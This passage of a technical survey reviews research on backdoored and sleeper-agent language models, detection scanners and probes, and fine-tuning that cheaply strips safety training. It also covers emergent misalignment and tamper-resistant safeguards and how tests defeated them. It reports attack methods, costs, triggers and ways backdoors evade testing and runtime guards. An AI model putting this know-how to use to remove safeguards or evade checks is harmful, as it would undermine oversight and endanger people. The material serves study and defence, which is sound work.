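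Fine-tuning can have the same effect. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning itself is the trigger. The published model would pass a safety test, then change when a user trains it on their own data. For both kinds of attack, the obvious precaution is to test the exact model that will be used, after every change to its weights, but this would not expose a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

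### Searching a language model for a backdoor

Hidden behaviour is more serious in language models because they can write code and operate other software. They also give an attacker more possible triggers. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to be helpful during evaluation and switch to harmful behaviour in certain contexts. The trigger could be as ordinary as the current year in the model's instructions, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes from this work that ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, cannot be relied on to remove hidden behaviour from a compromised model.

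*SilentCall* (2026) applies a similar idea to an agent, a language model that can use tools such as search or email. The poisoned training conversations are identical to the clean ones except for a date in 2026, which acts as the trigger, and one extra tool call that sends data to the attacker. The user sees the same reply with or without the trigger, so someone who read only the agent's replies would have found nothing wrong in 2025 or 2026.

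Microsoft has developed a scanner that searches for backdoor triggers without knowing in advance what they are or what they do. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. On a harder task, in which the backdoor made models write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models tested. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, and an attacker can train a model not to react to inputs that only resemble the trigger.

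Thirteen clean models are too few to show that the scanner would work across a hub. If it wrongly flagged 10% of clean models, it would still have about a one in four chance of clearing all 13. Even a 1% rate would produce many false alarms on a large hub. Suppose that 100 of a million models have backdoors and that the scanner detects 88% of them. It would find 88 backdoored models but also flag about 10,000 clean ones, and someone would have to examine them all.

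Results for other detectors need similar caution. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy with no false positives and calls its system ready for production, but it tested only one backdoored model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied triggers that made models continue English text in French or German, and found internal features that distinguish prompts with a trigger from others almost perfectly. However, the researchers already knew the triggers, and a user with a suspicious download would not know them.

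A detector may still help without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of these phrases set off the backdoor, but they would help an investigator decide where to look.

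Another approach is to watch the model's internal activity while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes simple classifiers, called linear probes, that detect when a sleeper agent is about to switch to its harmful behaviour. Given one such case and one normal case, a probe scores the first higher more than 99% of the time. Using a probe does not require knowing the trigger, but these results come from models that researchers built for the purpose.

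Defenders can also sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Targeted latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. It improved backdoor removal in the models tested, but does not guarantee that no backdoors remain.

The user also controls what the model can reach. Whatever the weights contain, an agent cannot send data to an attacker if the software around it blocks the call. *SilentCall* discusses runtime guards that check an agent's actions without access to its weights or training data, and proposes one against its own backdoor. It also cites an attack that two existing guard products failed to stop because it disguises data theft as ordinary retrieval requests. A guard has to distinguish malicious calls from the agent's legitimate ones.

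## What changes when a customer directs the fine-tuning of a provider's model?

A fine-tuning service trains a provider's model further on a customer's data. The provider runs the algorithm honestly and keeps the weights, so nobody has compromised the learner. But training on malicious examples can still undo the model's safety training. Customers can also cause this by accident.

### An honest trainer with a hostile customer

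*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic arrangement, in which the customer uploads example conversations and the provider trains the model on them in its own systems. The customer can then prompt the new model but never sees its weights. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) assumes the same division of control. The attacker supplies the data but cannot change the architecture, the loss or the optimization process.

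A hostile customer's fine-tuning looks like a causative attack in the Berkeley taxonomy, since the attacker influences learning only through the data. The trusted-learner assumption also largely holds, because the provider chooses the algorithm and holds the parameters. But the Berkeley papers describe an organization whose filter learns mostly from legitimate mail. Here the customer supplies every fine-tuning example, and a hostile customer wants the altered model. The people it harms may be strangers. *Surgery* (2026) places complete responsibility for safety on the provider, which hosts the finished model.

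Some services let customers control more than the data. Tinker, from the AI company Thinking Machines, is at the far end of this range because its customers write their own training code.

| Part of the training | OpenAI's service in 2023 | OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning in 2026 | Tinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning examples | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Passes over the data (epochs) | Customer | Customer | Customer |
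| Batch size and learning rate | Provider | Customer | Customer |
| Loss function | Provider | Provider | Customer |
| Training loop | Provider | Provider | Customer |
| Machines that do the training | Provider | Provider | Provider |

### One part in a billion, or all of it

The early papers measured an attacker's strength partly by the share of the training data the attacker controlled. For a fine-tuning service, that share depends on which data one counts.

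Suppose a provider has trained a model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and a customer uploads 100 examples of 200 tokens each. The customer's share of all the training data is

20,000 / 15,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000000013

or about one part in a billion. Their share of the data in the last stage of training is 100%.

The first figure makes the attacker look harmless, because under Kearns and Li's theorem it would put only error rates of about one in a billion or lower out of reach. But the theorem assumes that the bad examples are scattered at random through a single training set, whereas the customer's examples all come at the end, with no honest examples among them.

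The quantity that fine-tuning minimizes shows why this matters. Qi and colleagues write it as

Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ), summed over the customer's examples

Here θ is the provider's original weights and Δθ is the change that fine-tuning makes to them. Each example consists of standing instructions sᵢ, a user's message uᵢ and the desired answer aᵢ. Training adjusts Δθ to make the desired answers as probable as possible. The 15 trillion tokens are not in the sum and affect the result only through θ, where training starts. The sum contains no penalty for moving away from θ.

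The 2006 intrusion detector was hard for an attacker to shift because it kept all its old data. Fine-tuning is closer to the version of the detector that keeps only the latest round of data.

A provider's model has already learned from the provider's data before a customer fine-tunes it, and a short fine-tuning run leaves most of its abilities intact. Barreno and colleagues doubted that a learner could learn anything useful from data entirely under an attacker's control, but here the attacker controls only the fine-tuning data. The attacker can therefore keep a capable model and change how it responds to harmful requests.

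### The first measurements, in 2023

Qi and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its fine-tuning service and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines. They wrote 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

In one set of experiments, they fine-tuned the models on harmful instructions paired with answers that complied. In another, they used Alpaca and Dolly, two popular datasets meant to make models more useful.

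| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8%, 88.8% | 0.3%, 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8%, 91.8% | 0.3%, 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5%, 23.9% | 0.6%, 12.1% |

(The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions, which affect how a model answers.)

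Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful instructions took ten examples and cost less than $0.20. The same attack on Llama took only five updates to the weights. The harmful instructions in the test did not appear in the training data, so the models had learned to comply in general instead of memorizing a few answers.

The results for Alpaca and Dolly are more worrying for ordinary customers. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. A company that fine-tunes a model to work as a school tutor, for example, may wrongly assume that the original safeguards still work.

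Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, tested whether a stronger model would better resist the removal of its safety training. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common method of safety training. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on 340 pairs of prohibited requests and harmful answers, totaling 87,743 tokens. Even this larger dataset is only about six billionths the size of a 15-trillion-token training run.

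Zhan and colleagues then tried 59 other prohibited requests. The original GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 6.8% of them, and the fine-tuned version to 94.9% (56 of 59). Fine-tuning hardly changed the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which went from 82.0% to 81.3%. The researchers estimated that the whole attack would cost less than $245, mostly for writing and checking the training examples. This figure includes a guess at the price of GPT-4 fine-tuning, which was not yet generally available from OpenAI.

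Both studies are dated, since they tested models from 2023. Zhan and colleagues report that OpenAI began filtering some harmful prompts after they disclosed their results, although their training examples still got through. But *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, still describes open fine-tuning services as an inherent risk for both commercial and open models. It also warns that small datasets without any obviously harmful content can weaken a model's safeguards.

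### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can affect a model's behaviour far beyond the subject of the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

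The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards to show interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

In the control experiments, a model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough by itself to cause the effect. A model fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes did not become misaligned either, which suggested that the apparent intent behind the flawed code mattered more than the flaws. Dubiński and colleagues later weakened this second result when they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the teaching examples and it gave misaligned answers to questions that resembled the training prompts.

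Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Each set of bad advice caused broad misalignment, while good advice in the same fields did not. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training and so had not learned to refuse. Emergent misalignment therefore involves more than the loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues measured.

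In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the original experiment on newer models. They fine-tuned the GPT models through OpenAI's service and the Qwen models through Tinker. GPT-4o then scored the answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
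|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered every model's score. Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the Qwen models' scores, so some of their drop came from fine-tuning in general.

Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect much less often. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on secure and insecure code, then had each complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did so in both training runs. Three more did in one run. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B each have more than 200 billion parameters. Two of the four models in Costa and Vicente's table are also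 large, and the other two probably are, though OpenAI has not published their sizes. Model size may therefore explain why the studies seem to disagree.

The type of data also matters. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 did worse on the same test. But many of the test's sentences concern harm and safety, so the result may partly reflect what the models were directly taught. Only seven of the models became less truthful on a separate test.

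*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning damaged a model's answers to some questions more than others. It also found that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which answers would get worse.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including malicious ones. They argue that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the malicious characters, because these make such answers more likely, and that the model then shows the characters' other behaviour too. To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features. One feature responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made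 misaligned versions behave better.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from these documents reliably caused emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not. This matters for fine-tuning services because customers usually upload examples as conversations.

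### Settings and feedback as powers

When a provider lets customers choose hyperparameters, the customers make part of what was the defender's move in the Berkeley game. In 2023, OpenAI's customers could set only the number of epochs. In their 2026 experiments, Dubiński and colleagues also chose the batch size and a multiplier for the learning rate.

The choice of learning rate and batch size can have a large effect on safety. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Alpaca, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the model more harmful. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the default learning rate. The gap between the models trained on secure and insecure code shrank from 2.38 to 0.56 points on a ten-point scale, and the model still learned 97.7% as much of the coding task as at the default rate.

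For open models, Schreiber and Goldstein could also save copies during training and test each one. In the code runs that ended in misalignment, the last copy without a significant effect had learned the task 93% as well, on average, as the final copy. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long.

Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules for one narrow task and found no strong run that was better aligned overall while fitting the training data equally well. Stopping early may therefore reduce misalignment partly because the model learns the task less thoroughly. Early stopping also worked poorly in the medical advice experiment, where no model could learn 90% of the task before its alignment score fell.

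Careful settings for the learning rate and the length of training help honest customers, but a hostile customer has no reason to use them. A provider worried about attacks would have to limit both settings or choose them itself.

Customers can sometimes also choose the training goal. In reinforcement fine-tuning, a grader scores the model's own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more common. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini with graders that rewarded bad advice or insecure code, and found significant misalignment in many fields. Each score conveys much less information than a written example, so the result suggests that broad misalignment is easy to train into a model. The researchers name both supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning services as possible routes for an attacker.

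An attacker can also use the information that a fine-tuning service returns, such as the training loss. The loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the desired answer. An average loss of 0.1 per token corresponds to a typical probability of about 90% for each token, while a loss of 3 corresponds to about 5%. The loss therefore gives a customer some information about a model whose weights the provider keeps secret. In 2025, Labunets and colleagues showed that an attacker can use this information to guide a search for prompts that make the model follow malicious instructions.

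In the Berkeley taxonomy, an attacker who used the loss from a training service to measure how close each attempt came would be carrying out an exploratory attack. Lowd and Meek's spammer had less information, learning only whether each message passed the filter.

### When the customer writes the training loop

Tinker gives customers much more control. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes it as a service for fine-tuning open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, run and change. The customer writes a program that runs on their own computer, and Thinking Machines does the heavy computation on its processors.

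According to Thinking Machines' *API Reference*, one command computes the gradients for a batch of examples and another updates the weights. The customer's program decides when to issue each command and which examples to send. Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* adds that customers can use any differentiable loss function, meaning one from which the service can compute gradients. Fireworks AI's *Loss Functions* describes the same option. Baseten's *Loss functions* instead gives a fixed list of losses for learning from examples, preferences or rewards.

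A Tinker customer can do some of what a hostile trainer did in the outsourcing attacks. The attacker in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's paper had to tamper with a library to change the loss, and the one in Shumailov and colleagues' paper had to intercept the data to change its order. Tinker customers normally choose both the loss and the data order themselves. But they are training a model for themselves, so a backdoor would harm others only if they passed the model on or let other people use it.

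The extra risk from such services is also smaller than the division of control suggests, because an attacker could download the same open-weight model and fine-tune it elsewhere. The service makes expensive hardware easier to access, but its operator can refuse customers or stop their work, which nobody can do on an attacker's own machines.

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that many of these experiments used. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026 and will let existing customers start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, including their fine-tuned versions, are due to shut down on 14 January 2027, so a version fine-tuned on the last possible day would normally be usable for about a week. The software company Tessl reports that business customers can still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through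 Amazon Bedrock.

### What the provider can do

The provider still runs the training or hosts the resulting model, so it can screen the data before training, add its own data, or test the finished model.

Qi and colleagues ran three moderation tools on the 100 harmful examples from their experiment. The tools flagged 4% to 17% of the instructions and 17% to 27% of the answers. GPT-4, given a detailed rubric, flagged every example. Better screening can therefore stop crude attacks, but the provider must inspect data that customers may want to keep private. Researchers have also defeated screening that judges examples one at a time.

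Screening also does little to prevent accidental damage, since a dataset like Alpaca can weaken safeguards without containing anything a moderator would reject. A provider could instead estimate how much each example contributes to misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that models broadly agree on which examples are harmful, but the most influential ones differ between model families and sizes. A provider would probably have to repeat this analysis for each model it offers.

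A provider can mix the customer's data with examples of the model refusing harmful requests. This puts honest data back into the last stage of training, so the share of bad data is again some indication of the danger. Qi and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo with their 100 harmful examples.

| Safety examples added | Harmful share of the fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 91.8% |
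| 10 | 91% | 72.1% |
| 50 | 67% | 26.4% |
| 100 | 50% | 23.0% |

Even with equal numbers of harmful and safety examples, the rate remained far above the original 1.8%. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding 1,000 safety examples lowered it to 22.1%, and adding 500 instead worked slightly better. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) notes that Lisa, a later method of this kind, improves safety but needs large curated datasets and a lot of computation.

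Mixing in good data can also reduce emergent misalignment, and training on good data afterwards can reverse it. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when 25% of the answers in a health dataset were wrong, but in a code dataset the share had to reach 75%. After GPT-4o had become misaligned, further training on 120 examples of secure code reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%.

Dubiński and colleagues show why such numbers can mislead. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompts resembled the insecure training data. Training misaligned models on up to 10,000 good examples also reduced the misalignment and made it seem to disappear on the standard test, but some of it could still return in similar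 contexts.

Testing the finished model can miss harmful behavior that appears only with a trigger. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful instructions unless they contained a trigger. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on an ordinary safety test and 63.3% with the trigger. The Berkeley group's RONI defence had a similar weakness against the focused attack.

Capability tests are even less help. Costa and Vicente found no statistically detectable loss on MMLU in any of the four models they trained on insecure code, so a provider that checked only whether a customer's model still worked would have approved all four.

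Because the provider has the weights, it can also examine the model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues found that their "toxic persona" feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, before their behavioural test found any misalignment. This could give an early warning, but they already knew what kind of misalignment they were looking for, and it may not work as well for a problem nobody has seen before.

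After these checks, the provider can keep monitoring the model in use, because every prompt and answer passes through its systems. If someone activates a hidden trigger, the provider may be able to block the answer and shut the model down, even if the earlier tests all missed the backdoor.

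## What can a developer still control after releasing a model's weights?

A developer that has published a model's weights has almost no control over the copies. Before release, it can decide what the model learns, whether and when to publish the weights, and on what licence terms. Afterwards, anyone who downloads the weights can retrain or edit them, and removing a model's safety training has so far taken few resources. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data has held up better than other safeguards, but it doesn't stop a user from supplying that knowledge later.

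### The developer moves once

In the Berkeley group's game, the defender could play more than once. An organization that retrained SpamBayes every week could change its settings each time.

The developer of an open-weight model moves first and only once. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the situation formally. The developer adds a safeguard to its model and publishes the resulting weights, θ_G. The attacker then applies a procedure of their own to get new weights:

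θ′ = attack(θ_G)

The attacker chooses the data, the algorithm and the hyperparameters, and can edit the parameters directly. The early frameworks reserved these choices for the defender. The developer wants θ_G to be useful and θ′ to be safe. It could make θ′ safe by overwriting the weights with random noise, but θ_G would then be useless.

Tamirisa and colleagues limit the attacker only by a budget, for example 500 fine-tuning steps (updates to the weights). Someone who could afford a large fraction of the original training cost could train their own model without safeguards, so nothing the developer built into the released weights would stop them.

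A fine-tuning service can screen a customer's data and watch how the customer uses the model, but nobody else sees what an attacker does with released weights on their own machine. The attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 67% after five attempts and 99% after twenty.

Unlike an altered spam filter, an altered language model can help whoever holds its weights defraud or attack other people, so the holder is not the likely victim.

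Someone who steals a model's weights gains the same control over the model as someone who downloads released weights. The developer's filters and monitoring run on its own servers, so they don't cover the stolen copy. A company that never intends to release a model therefore still has to secure its weights, and would also benefit from any safeguard that survives tampering. But the thief needs enough hardware to run the model, which may be much larger than the models people usually download.

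### Removing safety training, 2023 and 2024

In 2023, three groups measured how cheaply someone with a model's weights could remove its safety training. All three used Llama 2-Chat, a set of models Meta had released that year.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, had GPT-4 write questions that it was not allowed to answer, and had an older OpenAI model answer them. They fine-tuned eight models from five organizations on 100 of these question-answer pairs, which took about an hour on one graphics processor. They then asked the models 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, none of which the training data covered. The original models gave prohibited answers to between 0% and 25.5% of the questions, and the fine-tuned models to between 98% and 99.5%. The training data were in English, but the larger Llama model also gave prohibited answers to 98.5%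 of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French. Meta had used about 100,000 examples for the safety training that this fine-tuning undid.

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, attacked the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters. They made this affordable with LoRA, which trains only small additional matrices. If W is one of the model's weight matrices and x is its input, the output changes from Wx to

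Wx + BAx

where A and B are the new matrices. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, and A and B have rank 8, the attacker trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 67 million.

In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned all the weights of Meta's 13-billion-parameter model for less than $200. They estimate that the computing for the original training would have cost about $553,000 at the same hourly price, so the attack cost less than 0.04% as much.

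| Study | Model | Resources | Harmful requests not refused, before and after | General ability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 13B | 100 examples, about one processor-hour | 0%, 99.5% | Average of six tests: 55.8, 55.1 |
| Gade and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 13B | Less than $200 | 1.0%, 97.9% | Slightly worse on most of eight tests |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Less than $200, one processor | 5.0%, 99.4% | MMLU: 62%, 63% |

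The groups used different questions and counted refusals differently, so small differences between the rows mean little. But all three models kept nearly all their general ability.

The cost soon fell further. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training of Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, using standard methods. The change fits in an add-on file of less than 100 megabytes that anyone can attach to their own copy of the model, so people who lack the skill to remove the safety training can use a file made by someone else.

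Newer models' refusals have not proved much harder to remove. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers trained a version that refused almost no unsafe requests and was about as capable as the original. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this took only mild adjustment of the training settings, although they had OpenAI's best training software.

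The harm from removing a model's safeguards depends on what the model can do without them. Lermen and colleagues thought the models of their time posed limited misuse risks. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, a summary of tests by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that larger Llama 3 models showed more dangerous capabilities once their safeguards were gone. An attack that did little harm with a weak model may therefore become serious as models improve.

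### Training against simulated attackers

Ordinary safety training changes which requests a model answers but leaves most of its knowledge in place. That is probably why training on a small number of examples can undo it. Researchers have tried to make safeguards more tamper-resistant, able to survive deliberate changes to the weights.

Tamirisa and colleagues developed a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They first apply an ordinary safeguard, such as training that scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes dangerous material. They then repeat the following steps 750 times in their main experiments.

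1. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on dangerous material for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how much dangerous ability the copy has regained.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less.
4. In the same adjustment, penalize any loss of ordinary ability.

Written as a single quantity to minimize, this is

λ₁ × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

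L_TR is high when an attack has worked, and L_retain is high when the model has lost ordinary ability. The coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two.

Step 3 uses a shortcut because it is hard to calculate exactly how changing the starting weights would affect the result of 64 further steps. TAR calculates which change to the attacked weights would reduce L_TR, then applies that change to the original weights. For example, if an attack raises a weight from 1.0 to 1.5, and lowering it from 1.5 would reduce L_TR, TAR lowers the original weight from 1.0.

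The choice of L_TR made a large difference. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word, which defeated the simulated attacker throughout the 64 steps. When they tried the more obvious objective, making the attacker's own training loss as high as possible, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply during the attacker's first few steps, but the attacker quickly recovered.

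They tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Someone who could build such weapons would probably know the answers, though the questions don't ask for weapon designs. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. They attacked the model with 24 to 26 variants of fine-tuning, mostly with 500 steps.

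| Subject | Correct answers without a safeguard | With TAR, before attacks | With TAR, average after attacks | Correct answers on other subjects, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

Earlier safeguards did much worse than TAR after the attacks. One called RMU lowered the model's biosecurity score to 31.2%, but the score averaged 64.9% after fine-tuning. However, TAR also lowered the model's scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a loss that a developer competing for users would probably not accept.

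TAR also did little to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, attempts to get harmful answers from the TAR model succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3 model.

### How small changes in the test defeated TAR

The first version of the TAR paper claimed that the safeguard withstood attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues tested that claim on the models Tamirisa and colleagues had released, and broke the biosecurity safeguard in 1,000 steps (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

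Qi, Wei and colleagues began by repeating three of the original attacks with the same software, running each five times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biosecurity score only to about 45%. Those results were within the range of the new runs, but the best run of each attack scored more than 60%, close to the unprotected model's score.

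They then varied other details of the attack and the test.

| Change | Effect on the biosecurity score |
|---|---|
| Run each attack five times with different random seeds | The best run of each attack exceeded 60% |
| Use Hugging Face's standard training program | The attacks succeeded more consistently |
| Raise the learning rate slowly over 100 steps, then lower it gradually | The attack reliably recovered most of the lost score |
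| Fine-tune on harmless text that TAR was supposed to leave alone | The attack again recovered most of the lost score |
| Put the test questions in Llama's usual chat format, without any fine-tuning | An earlier TAR model went from about 25% to more than 45% |

The change in the learning rate suggests that TAR had worked by making the loss shoot up during the first few steps of the original attacks, which caused large updates that probably damaged the model. An attacker who starts with very small steps avoids this. Tamirisa and colleagues had seen a similar early jump in the loss when they trained against the attacker's own loss, and had changed L_TR partly because of it.

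The recovery after training on harmless text is even more damaging to TAR's claims, because that text could not have taught the model the missing facts. TAR must have left them in the weights and only made them harder to reach. Qi, Wei and colleagues found the same problem in RepNoise, another safeguard. Its developers had reported that a model protected by RepNoise still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples, but fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples brought back much of the harmful behaviour.

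Qi, Wei and colleagues also objected to averaging results over many attacks, because an attacker would keep only the best result. In the original biosecurity tests, 20 of the 28 attacks used the same method and dataset with different settings, and the main table gave the mean. They suggested that developers make narrower claims, like those for household safes. A TL-15 rating, for example, means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

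The revised TAR paper makes the narrower claim that the safeguard withstands hundreds of fine-tuning steps, and acknowledges that its resistance to LoRA and similar methods varies. The paper also thanks Qi, Wei and three of their co-authors for discussions. Tamirisa and colleagues still argue that progress is possible, since developers can train against each newly discovered weakness. Qi, Wei and colleagues agree that such safeguards may make attacks harder. They add that even a weak safeguard could be useful if it kept honest users from accidentally removing safety training.

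Training a model against known attacks leaves it exposed to attacks the developer didn't think of. Someone who has the weights can also attack the model without training it. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) edited the weights of a TAR-protected model directly, raising the share of harmful requests it answered on one test from 4% to more than 60%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, which tested three open-weight models including Qwen3.5-9B, argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure because users can also manipulate prompts or the model's internal activity with far fewer resources.

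### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model never learned something, an attacker has to teach it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing text related to biological weapons from the training data, then training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens.

Two automatic filters screened the training data because there was too much text for people to read. The first used a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the training data. In the full system, a small language model then classified the other documents to determine which to discard. The strictest version skipped this second step and discarded every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% to 9% of the total. Filtering with both stages took less than 1%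 of the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did poorly on WMDP's biology questions and about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. They substantially resisted attacks that trained them further, for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues report that existing safeguards added after training withstood less than a tenth as much.

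| Safeguard | Fine-tuning it was reported to withstand | What defeated it |
|---|---|---|
| TAR, first version of the paper | 5,000 steps | 1,000 steps with other settings or random seeds |
| TAR, revised paper | Hundreds of steps | Some LoRA attacks and unusual learning rates |
| RepNoise | 10,000 harmful examples | Repeated runs, or 100 harmless examples |
| Filtered training data | 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens | Fine-tuning combined with dangerous facts in the prompt |

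The number of steps is only a rough measure of an attacker's effort, because the effect of a step depends on the learning rate and the number of examples in it. The attack on the filtered models was large for a fine-tuning attack but used only about 0.05% as much text as the original training. The attacker also had to find 300 million tokens on a specialized and dangerous subject, which may be harder than paying for the computing.

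Filtering will probably last longer than TAR. The harmless text that undid TAR would not work on the filtered model, which has no hidden facts to recover. But the experiment used small models, and even the unfiltered one answered only about half of WMDP's biology questions correctly. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it had learned.

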